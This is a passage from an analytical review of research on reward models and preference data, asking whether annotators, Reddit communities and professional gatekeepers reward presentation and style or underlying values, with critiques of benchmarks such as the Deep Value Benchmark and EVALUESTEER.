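Other results point more clearly to presentation. On pairs they had not seen, the reward models relied heavily on length and compliance, and they had to memorize the cases in which someone chose the shorter answer or the refusal. The models predicted an intermediate group of pairs only moderately well even after training on them, and this group's features included opinionated answers on political topics. Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively suggest that the better answer in these pairs depends on the user's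 own position. If so, a single reward model would do poorly where people's values conflict.

One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models couldn't use authorship as a cue. Information about the annotator mattered more there. The reward models did worst on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this result as an artifact of recruitment.

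But the second wave was meant to bring in less educated people, so wave and education almost coincide, and the data can't separate their effects. Movva and colleagues found that preferences in the same dataset do vary with education, including the preference between prose and lists. The apparent artifact may instead reflect less educated people's tastes, which the reward models had not learned.

These reward models had only one billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with three billion gave strongly correlated scores and the same conclusions. But many reward models are much larger, and *WorldPM* found that reliance on style tends to weaken with scale. None of the 84 features records which position a response takes, so an influence of values could show up only indirectly, through the identity of the annotator or the model.

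### Rankings that control for style

Rankings of chatbots have to deal with the same mixture of style and quality. LMArena's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each response. A chatbot that writes long, well-formatted answers might earn a high score for its formatting. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, introduced "style control", which adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

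P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄)))

The four differences, d₁ to d₄, are in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates their weights and the chatbots' scores together from the votes. Each score then estimates how well a chatbot would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If A's longer and better formatted answers account for 0.30 of that lead, 0.11 remains, and A would win about 53% of votes if both chatbots' answers were equally long and well formatted.

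LMArena later added emojis and emotional tone to the features its style control adjusts for. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, warn that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Longer answers may also be more complete. Style control can therefore remove credit that a chatbot deserved. It can also leave some effects of style in the score, because it counts headings but not, for example, slang. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time, which isn't part of the text.

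Style can predict a good deal of LMArena's voting without any information about what the answers mean. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u used eleven simple measures, including word count, reading level, bullet points and crude scores for flattery and hedging, and reached an AUC of 0.656 on 98,000 votes. Movva and colleagues' reward model scored 0.716 on LMArena. Guessing scores 0.5, so the simple measures achieved about 72% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

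The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different selections of votes, and a personal blog is a weak source. Still, the blog's analysis is close to the presentation-only baseline that DSP lacks, and its result is high. However, both this analysis and style control, which gives everyone the same weights, describe LMArena's voters as a whole, so neither can show whether programmers and poets among them want different styles.

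### What people say they want

In their October 2026 study of PRISM, Chen and colleagues compared the features people reward with the priorities they state. Before talking to any model, participants had rated how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity, safety and reflecting their own values. They then scored 29,347 responses from 1 to 100.

Length, which did not appear in the survey, had the strongest link to the scores. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

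These figures control for which model wrote the response. Model identity and position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation, and adding all twelve text features raised this only to 25.6%. When both responses came from the same model, longer ones still scored higher, but the effect was only 1.8 points.

People's stated priorities barely predicted which text features they rewarded. For instance, people who prioritized factuality did not reliably prefer responses with more numbers and names. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model, they found that people who cared about an attribute gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. The seven attributes therefore correspond to something in people's judgments that simple counts of words and phrases don't measure.

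This makes the preference for length harder to interpret. Participants considered longer responses more factual and informative, and thought they covered more viewpoints. Someone who chooses a longer response may be treating its length as a sign that it is informative. A statistical analysis would then record a preference about presentation, even though the person was trying to choose the better response.

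Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. People can evidently describe some of their tastes in presentation if they get a chance to raise the subject.

People can also perceive the same style differently. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small dataset of 314 chatbot conversations in which users rated how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. These ratings correlated strongly with how much users liked the conversation, at 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. Outside judges' ratings of the same similarity correlated only weakly with users' preferences. Users may like chatbots that sound like them, or liking a chatbot may make them feel that it does.

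Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between individuals, and the largest was over length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a spread of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. People differed less over refusal language, with a spread of 0.12, and less still over lists and headings, with a spread of 0.08. The twelve features hardly measure values, so this ranking can't show whether people differ more over style or over what is right.

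Personal information did little to help predict people's choices. A model without it ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding demographic details and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, while the most useful personal information, people's written feedback on other conversations, raised it by 0.13. A better general model, also without personal information, raised it by 1.11. Most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. With data of this size, a developer would gain more from improving the shared reward model than from customizing it.

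## Votes and verdicts in communities and professions

Most of the people in those datasets compared answers because researchers had asked them to. On the discussion site Reddit, people vote comments up or down for their own reasons. The site's thousands of communities, called subreddits, each vote on their own threads. Professionals also record judgments in the course of their work, as when a conference accepts a paper or a programmer merges someone else's code. These votes and decisions depend on many things besides the text.

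### Norms and values in Reddit votes

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of style and values in communities' votes. Given a post and two comments on it, its models predict which comment got the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). Some versions also learn from the comments' attributes. Nine attributes are "sociolinguistic norms": formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy. The other ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

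The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the gain over the model without attributes in brackets.

| Community | No attributes | Nine norms | Ten values | All nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 87.3 | 91.8 (+4.5) | 88.6 (+1.3) | 91.4 (+4.1) |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8 | 71.7 (+0.9) | 71.3 (+0.5) | 72.0 (+1.2) |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0 | 70.2 (+1.2) | 70.1 (+1.1) | 70.2 (+1.2) |
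| r/Conservative | 74.5 | 75.4 (+0.9) | 75.4 (+0.9) | 75.4 (+0.9) |
| r/destiny2 | 71.2 | 73.3 (+2.1) | 73.5 (+2.3) | 72.9 (+1.7) |
| r/KitchenConfidential | 77.4 | 78.0 (+0.6) | 78.3 (+0.9) | 78.2 (+0.8) |
| Average of 45 communities | 83.7 | 84.5 (+0.8) | 84.4 (+0.7) | 84.9 (+1.2) |

Values add more than norms in only two of the six communities, r/destiny2, which is about a video game, and r/KitchenConfidential, which is for restaurant workers. The margins are 0.2 and 0.3 points, and accuracy can vary by that much between training runs. The two lists tie in r/Conservative, where one might expect values to matter most. Norms have a clear lead only in r/humor, where a score for humor unsurprisingly helps to predict votes on jokes.

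On average the two lists are almost equally useful, but they seem to overlap a good deal. Their similar usefulness is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that communities' preferences are mostly style. If the lists carried separate information, their gains should roughly add up. In r/humor the sum would be 5.8 points, but the model with all nineteen attributes gains 4.1, less than the model with the norms alone. In r/Conservative, either list gives the whole gain by itself. Perhaps almost any extra attributes would help a little, and the comparison has no list of irrelevant ones to rule this out.

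The gains also don't measure how much of the voting is due to norms or values. The model without attributes reads the full text of each comment, so it can already learn that a community likes sarcasm or dislikes appeals to tradition. It is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the table doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from style and how much from values.

### How a program scores "tradition"

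The attribute scores come from small models trained on rewritten comments. Li and colleagues took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had a large language model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite each one at five levels of an attribute, for example from least to most supportive, while keeping its meaning. For each attribute, they then trained a small model to recognise which of two rewrites was meant to have more of it. The small models were right at least 98% of the time on new rewrites, but this shows only that they had learned to recognise each attribute as the large model expressed it.

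The published example suggests that rewriting a comment to change its supportiveness also changes much else. The middle version of a comment about a medical symptom has 18 words and a flat tone. The most supportive version has 49 words, begins "omg", thanks the person who posted, and adds that the symptom can be hard to live with. A model that learns "supportiveness" from such pairs may also learn length, informality and content.

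Another problem is that the value scores measure how strongly a comment's text expresses a value such as tradition, and voters can enjoy the comment without holding that value themselves. The model gives tradition and humor the most weight in r/2meirl4meirl, a community for bleak memes. Stimulation, which in Schwartz's theory is a desire for excitement and novelty, is among the most important attributes in r/AskHistorians. Li and colleagues interpret this as a liking for intellectually engaging content, but on that reading stimulation is close to quality. Empathy and supportiveness are listed as norms, although both are hard to tell apart from benevolence, which is listed as a value.

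Li and colleagues checked some of the weights against human ratings of comments in r/AskHistorians. Stimulation correlated with votes at 0.10 and length at 0.12, while security and power, which had low weights in the model, correlated at −0.04 and −0.06. The order matches the model's weights, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in votes.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that communities' preferences differ from the general idea of a good comment than that communities differ in values. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained on these votes, predicted only 57.9% of them correctly. In r/AskHistorians it got 66.8% right, compared with 91.6% for Li and colleagues' model.

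### What a community's name adds

If communities want very different things, knowing which community is voting should make the vote much easier to predict. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *COMPO*, using more than a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. They trained one reward model on the questions and comments alone, and another on the same text plus the subreddit's name.

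| Topic of the subreddits | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The name never adds more than 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues point to gender and politics as areas where communities disagree because of their values. But the gain is larger for history than for politics, and they say that r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/History doesn't enforce such rules. The two history subreddits therefore differ in genre, or perhaps in standards of evidence, but hardly in politics or morals.

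One reason for the small gains is that the question often reveals the community. Someone who asks about string theory is probably writing in a subreddit about string theory, so the subreddit's name adds little. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in a second experiment, where they trained language models to write comments for a particular subreddit. The name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question.

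In that experiment, GPT-4 judged which of two comments would get more upvotes. It chose the comment from the model given the subreddit's name over the one from the model without it in 62% of cases for history, 60% for politics and 55 to 57% for the other topics. Human raters also preferred the first model's comments overall, by 46.5% to 37.1% with the rest ties, though their results for history were mixed. Their preference was strongest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%.

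The r/Conservative result may well involve values, since language models tend to lean liberal and a model with information about its audience can correct for this. However, Kumar and colleagues refer to "tones preferred by the relevant community" in describing the best examples. Only 58% of the raters were at least occasional users of the subreddit they rated. Newcomers prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes, which is enough time to pick up both how r/Conservative's members talk and what they believe.

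A more basic limitation of all Reddit data of this kind is that two communities never vote on the same pair of comments. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their idea with two communities that choose opposite answers to the same question about immigration, but each pair in their dataset comes from one thread in one subreddit. The lawyers and journalists in the earlier example judged the same 100 pairs, so their disagreement could be observed directly. With Reddit, a researcher can only infer disagreement from how communities vote on different material.

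### The same people in different communities

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines tone more closely, in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. A language model rewrote comments at five levels of a feature such as formality. A second model, trained on the subreddit's real votes, predicted each version's score. Changing "ty!" to "thank you", for example, makes a comment more formal, but it still expresses thanks. The post's title and the time also stay the same, so Park and colleagues attribute any change in the predicted score to formality.

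In the politics subreddits, formal and neutral comments do about equally well, and casual ones do much worse. r/askscience favors supportive comments more than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, does. These results are plausible, but nobody voted on the rewritten comments, and the model used to predict votes was right about only 74% of real pairs. Park and colleagues present their method as a way to measure "norms and values", yet the six features they chose are politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor, formality and verbosity. Because the method varies only tone and style, it can't show that a community cares about anything else.

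Park and colleagues' most useful finding here is about people who write in two communities. When users of r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit known for profanity and risky trades, wrote in r/stocks, they became more formal, polite and supportive, and less humorous. Their formality rose by 0.131 on Park and colleagues' scale and their politeness by 0.084. Their register changed with the situation, as Biber and Conrad would expect, and it is hard to believe that their values also changed each time they switched subreddits.

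People who wrote in both r/republican and r/democrats changed much less. Their politeness differed by 0.026 and their formality by 0.008, although the two communities disagree about politics. These people may be unusual, and the figures describe how they wrote, not how anyone voted. Still, the two comparisons show that register can differ greatly without a difference in values, and can be much the same in communities whose values are opposed.

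### What else affects a vote

Early comments collect more votes because more people see them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model given only the text averaged 80.9%, and adding information about timing raised this to 83.7%. This 2.8-point gain was more than twice the gain from all nineteen norms and values together.

To control for timing, Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if the winning comment appeared later than the losing one and still got at least twice as many upvotes. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that every winning comment in the dataset overtook an earlier one, and such comments may not be typical of what a community likes.

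Votes also depend on when they are cast. Li and colleagues trained their model on comments from 2022, and it was 84.9% accurate on unseen posts from that year. On comments from January 2023, its accuracy fell to 69.3%. A community's basic values presumably didn't change that quickly, so the model must have learned a good deal about passing topics or other temporary patterns.

Communities change as people join and leave. In 2021, members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. According to Park and colleagues' estimates, the new community came to favour more supportive and less humorous comments, while the original moved the other way. Both changes could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because people with different tastes had sorted themselves into different communities. A reward model for "the r/wallstreetbets community" would therefore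 have represented a different group of people after the split than before it.

Community rules also affect votes. r/askscience bans memes and jokes, so a member who downvotes a funny comment may be upholding the rule rather than expressing a dislike of humor. Moderators delete many comments before most members see them, so a reward model trained on votes learns only from the comments that remain.

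### Verdicts in seven fields

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered judgments from professions as well as online communities for *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. About 16 million of the judgments are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals, such as upvote or like counts. The judgments come from gatekeepers who accept or reject a text, experts who pick the best of many, and crowds.

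For each kind of judgment, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a proposed software change makes failing tests pass. The second adds criteria that people can state in words and a language model can score, such as whether the message accompanying the change explains what the change does and why. The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and their verdicts, with or without the scores from the checks and criteria.

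They measured each predictor by AUC and calculated how much of the full model's gain over guessing the checks and criteria can match:

stated share = (AUC of checks and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts stories, the checks alone score 0.609, the checks and criteria together score 0.665, and the full model scores 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the checks account for 37% (0.109 / 0.292) of what the full model can predict, and the checks and criteria together account for 57%. The other 43% is the unstated share, which the full model learned from examples and which none of the criteria express.

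These are the average unstated shares in 19 of the tasks:

| Field | Examples of the judgments | Unstated share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Accepted papers, papers chosen for talks, citations | 39% |
| Creative writing | Upvotes and followers for stories | 39% |
| Humor | Upvotes for jokes, winners of joke contests | 15% |
| Code | Merged changes, accepted answers | 14% |
| Comments on proposed US regulations | Whether the agency replied or changed the rule | 14% |
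| Mathematics | Accepted answers, upvotes | 12% |
| Press releases | Whether a news outlet covered them | 11% |

The figure for code is partly provisional because the full model for merged changes used a different training recipe from the others. Spangher and colleagues also withdrew their result for granted patents because of a mistake in the data. Each application came with passages about earlier inventions, but the passage the examiner had cited was added only for applications with a positive label. A model could use this difference to predict the label without learning anything about what examiners like. Such errors are easy to make, and their results can look just like evidence of an expert's hidden taste.

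Noise alone doesn't explain the full model's advantage over the criteria. When the two disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted papers, the ratio was 2.1.

### What the unstated share contains

Spangher and colleagues define the unstated share as whatever the full model can predict and the criteria can't. They don't call it style, though style may be hard to put into words, or values, though values may lie deeper than any checklist. They also say they have not shown it to be tacit knowledge in the human sense.

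Many of the stated criteria concern presentation. One of the strongest for stories is whether the prose has good rhythm when read aloud, and one for mathematics is whether the argument is brief and clear. So some preferences about style are stated and others are not. The same could be true of values, since a rubric can state a moral principle as easily as a punctuation rule.

Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated much higher than a rating based on the criteria alone, and described what these texts had in common. In 62% of the texts, they noticed a quality of the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they noticed how the text compared with others, usually that it was novel. Clear writing is presentation, but a twist is partly content, and novelty depends on what others have written.

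Specialised vocabulary doesn't explain the unstated share either. Mathematics has the most jargon of the seven fields in the table but one of the smallest unstated shares, while creative writing has nearly the least jargon and one of the largest unstated shares. Across tasks, the correlation between jargon and unstated share was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't rule out a role for register, because the checks may already cover features such as jargon and sentence length, which a program can easily count.

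For citations, much of what the criteria miss seems to be topic. Spangher and colleagues gave a predictor only the citation records of papers that used similar words, without any criteria. It reached an AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.627 for the criteria in the same experiment. Adding these records to the criteria closed 46% of the gap to the full model. Researchers evidently cite papers on subjects that other researchers are already citing, so they are selecting for content, and possibly following fashion. The same method did not help with jokes.

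Fiction gives the best reason to think that some unstated preferences are stylistic. Spangher and colleagues had language models write thousands of stories, then compared the stories that the two predictors rated highest. The predictor based on stated criteria favoured rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Most of these last qualities belong to style in Biber and Conrad's sense of aesthetic preference. However, no readers voted on the generated stories, so the difference is between two models of readers' taste.

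### When presentation counts as an error

Before interpreting the unstated share, Spangher and colleagues tried to remove the influence of features that predict a verdict but reflect how a text was collected, selected or placed in context rather than the quality of the work. They used a language model to identify these features, which they called spurious.

Some of these features clearly deserve the name, such as an answer's position on the page. But many describe presentation. For accepted papers, these include unidiomatic English and the rate of passive verbs; for stories, short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation; for comments on regulations, professional legal drafting; and for press releases, how far the writing departs from standard corporate prose. These presentation features are part of the answer to whether professional preferences are conventions of register.

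For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the 43 features on the list predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.668 for the stated quality criteria. This is about the closest the professional data come to a presentation-only baseline, but the list also includes features that aren't presentation, such as a link to the paper's code. Unidiomatic English may also go along with other disadvantages, such as having fewer experienced colleagues to comment on a draft, so reviewers could produce the same pattern by rejecting such papers for their content.

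As a strict test, Spangher and colleagues subtracted from the full model's scores everything that the spurious features could predict. The full model then stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks: story upvotes, citations and, narrowly, one task on comments about regulations. They consider the test too harsh to settle the other ten because, like LMArena's style control, it can remove credit for real quality. That is reasonable, but it means that in most of these tasks nobody can yet distinguish the experts' unstated taste from a set of features, many of which concern presentation.

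ICLR's reviewers also respond to things the models don't capture. Spangher and colleagues split each paper's reviewers in half and predicted the final decision from one half's average recommendation. This gave an AUC of 0.881, well above the full model's 0.777. Some advantage is inevitable because the decision depends on the reviews, but the two halves also agreed with each other fairly well. They may partly be agreeing on whether the work is correct, which is hard for a small language model to judge from the text.

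### One field, several preferences

Anyone training a reward model for "academia" would have to choose which academic judgment it should predict. Spangher and colleagues ranked 171 features and criteria by how well each predicted citations, and again by how well each predicted selection for a prize or a talk. The two rankings correlated at only 0.47. The papers that committees honour are therefore rather different from the papers that other researchers cite, even though both groups belong to the same profession.

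Spangher and colleagues also tested whether smaller groups within a field have opposing standards. Across eight tasks, they fitted separate weights for the criteria by story genre, government agency and research area. The separate versions predicted worse than a single shared version, partly because each had less data. This doesn't support the idea that subfields have opposing standards, but it doesn't rule it out.

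Moderators' decisions gave a different result. Spangher and colleagues used one set of criteria to predict which posts the moderators of nine subreddits had removed. When four communities about books and stories shared one set of weights, the AUC was 0.606. With separate weights for each community, it ranged from 0.696 in r/gameofthrones to 0.837 in r/books, so the importance of the criteria varied between communities. This is the best evidence in the dataset for customizing a model to a community, but it comes from people who enforce rules. A moderator who removes a post may be upholding a rule about formatting or one about decency, and the label doesn't record which.

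### Asking experts for their reasons

These verdicts are also about texts that people wrote for other people, so they can't show how professionals would choose between two AI answers. When doctors, scientists or lawyers compare AI answers, they can explain their choices, and researchers can count how often the reason was accuracy, depth or presentation.

Such counts would be useful but not decisive. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which scientific reviewers formed an overall judgment first and then used the official criteria to justify it. They also cite judges who said they decided by hunch and reasoned later. Li and colleagues worry about a related bias, in which an annotator choosing between recommendations may pick the nature documentary over the reality show because it sounds more respectable. Experts may likewise say they preferred a medical answer for its accuracy, since that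 is the most respectable reason, even when a clear layout made the answer seem more accurate.

Separate ratings are more informative than a single choice with a reason attached. For example, the lawyers who compared legalese with plain English rated a contract's enforceability separately from its overall quality. The overall ratings alone would not have shown whether the lawyers liked the wording or thought it made the contract stronger.

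## Experiments that separate style from values

The experiments on legalese were informative because lawyers compared the same material in two wordings. Data on upvotes and acceptance decisions rarely include such comparisons. A comment that sounds scholarly often also contains more facts and takes positions that scholars tend to hold, so a model could predict its votes from its style, its facts or its positions. Researchers can statistically control only for the features they have measured.

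An experimenter can instead change one feature, keep the others fixed, and see whether the choice changes. For the toy reward model described earlier, the experimenter could compare an answer that has only the academic wording with one that has only the academic outlook. The answer with the higher score would show which feature has more weight.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark around such pairs. It uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five come from Schwartz's theory. It also uses 20 shallow preferences, each with two opposite options, such as formal and informal address. A language model turned combinations of these values and preferences into choices between two AI assistants in eight settings, including healthcare, law and education.

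The model under test first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one imaginary user, who always picks the assistant with a particular value and a particular surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that acts fairly and speaks informally. The final choice swaps the pairings, so one assistant avoids harm but speaks informally, and the other acts fairly but speaks formally. The model predicts which one the user would pick, and its score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

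In one published item, user3760 chooses an assistant for legal work. Four times, the user picks an assistant that avoids causing harm and sends regular updates over one that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. In the test choice, one assistant avoids harm but interrupts only when necessary, while the other looks for errors to fix and sends frequent, detailed updates. A model's prediction shows whether it followed the user's value of avoiding harm or the user's taste for regular updates.

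The item is harder than it looks because avoiding mistakes and correcting them are similar aims, while the difference in updates is obvious. One of the four examples also includes the claim that keeping the user informed may help prevent problems, which makes the updates look like part of avoiding harm.

Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the value in only 30% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts on a smaller sample of the questions. One asked the model to write a short rationale before answering, and the other told it to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences.

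| Model | Rationale first | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
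| Average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed values more often than the larger one. Models did worse when they wrote a rationale, apparently because surface features kept appearing in the rationales. The explicit instruction helped a little, but no model reached 0.50 even with it.

The number of examples made almost no difference, as the toy formula would predict. The rates were 0.31 for the shortest prompts and 0.30 for the others.

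The rate did vary with the user's value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, which here meant considering everyone's welfare. Models were also more likely to follow values they rated as distinct from other values. This suggests that part of the problem is how noticeable a value is in the text. An assistant that respects religious custom stands out more than one that tries to avoid harm, because almost any assistant would claim to avoid harm.

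### What people checked

Besides the ratings that sorted deep values from shallow preferences, the benchmark included two checks with human participants. In one, 20 crowdworkers learned which of two values a user preferred and then predicted which assistant the user would choose. They predicted the assistant with that value in 91% of 200 trials, so people can evidently recognise the values in the descriptions and find it plausible that a value would guide the choice.

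In the other, 21 people were given descriptions of each assistant's value and surface feature, and matched them to the assistants. They were right 98% of the time. This is weaker evidence about the values, because they could have matched the descriptions by the surface features alone.

Language models did about as well as people on both checks, scoring 95% and 99%. They can therefore recognise a value when the prompt names it, but they fail to infer it from a series of choices. However, no people took the main test, and they might also conclude that user3760 likes updates. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to say that the models' 0.30 shows a weakness specific to machines.

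### Objections to the benchmark

The examples don't determine a right answer. User3760's four choices fit a concern about harm and a liking for updates equally well, and the prompt gives no other information about the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Guessing would produce a score of 0.50, but it isn't clear that a sensible reader would score the same.

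The explicit instruction partly answers this objection, because it specifies which kind of reason should take priority. The average of 0.33 with that instruction is therefore more damaging than the 0.30 without it. But the model still had to identify which feature was the value, and a lawyer who insists on regular updates might well see that as transparency, which is a value.

The benchmark is also limited as a test of register because its descriptions mention the assistants' surface features without demonstrating them. Both of user3760's options are in the same bland prose, so a model that predicts the formal assistant is given only a description of formal language. The benchmark tests whether models generalize from concrete features or abstract ones, and style is only one kind of concrete feature.

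The models also learned about each user from a prompt, whereas a reward model learns by updating its weights on thousands of labels. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied reward training directly by training two reward models on human preference pairs. For each pair, they used simple rules to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in the chosen response, while trying to keep its content. They then measured how much the gap between its score and the rejected response's score changed, and whether the rejected response now scored higher.

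These edits often substantially changed the gap between the scores that an ordinarily trained model gave two responses, and sometimes reversed which response scored higher. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where style works against the correct response, the smaller model was right only 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the Easy part it was right 91.3% of the time. When Liu and colleagues gave less weight during training to pairs whose score gap depended on surface features, accuracy rose to 50.0% on the Hard part and from 80.5% to 88.7% on safety questions.

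Weights based on measurements from before training made the model worse than ordinary training did, while weights based on measurements updated throughout training helped most. The model therefore seems to start relying on presentation as it learns from the labels. This answers the objection that only prompted models rely on presentation, although RM-Bench mostly tests style against correctness, not values. The rule-based edits may also have removed some useful content.

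The remaining doubt is whether the 0.30 result holds for newer models. The benchmark covers models from 2024 to April 2025, and several generations have appeared since. Size made no difference, but newer models differ in much more than size, and many reason at length before answering. The 50-word rationales are a poor substitute for that reasoning.

The DSP dataset resembles the first half of the Deep Value Benchmark, in which values and style vary together, but it has no equivalent of the second half, which separates them. If reward models have the same tendency as the nine language models tested on that benchmark, they will learn the style rather than the values.

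### Crossing values with style

*EVALUESTEER* does vary how the answers are written. It tests whether a model can pick the answer that suits a particular user, given a description of that user's values and style preferences. The values come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Researchers often summarise its results on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

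The researchers selected 18 real respondents with varied combinations of values. They paired each one with all 16 combinations of four style preferences, producing 288 simulated users. The preferences were for long or short answers, hard or easy reading, confident or tentative claims, and a warm or cold tone. They also matched 24 survey statements to questions that people had asked chatbots in the PRISM study, and had GPT-4o write two answers to each question from opposite positions. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in contrasting styles.

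For each question and each of the four style dimensions, the researchers formed six kinds of pair. In four of them, the answers take different positions, and their styles may match or differ. In the other two, the answers take the same position and differ only in style. The total is

24 questions × 4 style dimensions × 6 kinds of pair × 288 users = 165,888 comparisons.

One question is "Should I believe in God?" The simulated user said in a survey that God is not important in their life, and likes long, complex, tentative and warm answers. One answer describes faith as one of several sources of meaning, alongside relationships, hobbies and secular philosophy. The other describes belief in God as a source of purpose and moral guidance. Both are long, so the correct choice depends on the user's view of religion. But that view takes up one line of a long profile that also covers the user's neighbours,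 trust in the World Bank and newspaper reading.

The researchers tested four general language models as judges and two Skywork reward models. Without a profile, accuracy was 42%. With the full profile of about 200 value statements and four style statements, the best result was about 75%. With only the relevant facts, it was over 99%.

That last figure is mostly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when it had those facts. The gap of about 25 points still shows that models have trouble finding the one statement that matters among 200, even when the answers are easy to tell apart. Two of the judges improved, mainly on values, when they reasoned first. In the Deep Value Benchmark, writing a rationale had the opposite effect. This may be because *EVALUESTEER* states the user's values outright, so a model that reasons can look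 for them instead of inferring them from choices.

### When the two cues conflict

In some pairs, one answer took the user's position in a style the user disliked, and the other used the preferred style but fitted the user's values less well. The prompt gave both sets of preferences without ranking them. All six models favoured style. On average, they chose the answer in the preferred style about 66% of the time, 33 percentage points more often than the answer with the preferred position. For one of the Skywork reward models, the gap was 47 points.

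The long list of values could have obscured the relevant one, so the researchers repeated the test with four style statements and four value statements, at least one of which was relevant, and style still came out ahead.

That result is robust within this benchmark, but the comparison probably favored style. The instructions for rewriting asked for "maximum contrast" in style, while the instructions for the original answers asked GPT-4o to work the position into an ordinary reply without drawing attention to it. The less suitable answer was sometimes only more neutral. On abortion, for example, it might avoid taking the user's side without opposing it. The test therefore compared a large change of style with a modest change of position. Because the two have no common unit, the result can't show that style influences models' choices more than position does in general. A fairer test would vary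 the strength of both and find the point at which the choice switches.

The style statements were also easier to apply, because "They prefer warm, friendly responses" describes the answer itself, whereas a statement about God's importance has to be connected to what an answer implies about religion. Some of the preference for style may again reflect how easy style is to recognise.

Even without a profile, most models preferred long answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The models also tended to favour cold, formal and difficult prose over warm and easy prose. A developer who trains such a model on a field's preferences therefore starts with these biases, which may favour academic answers over a talk-show host's before anyone supplies a label.

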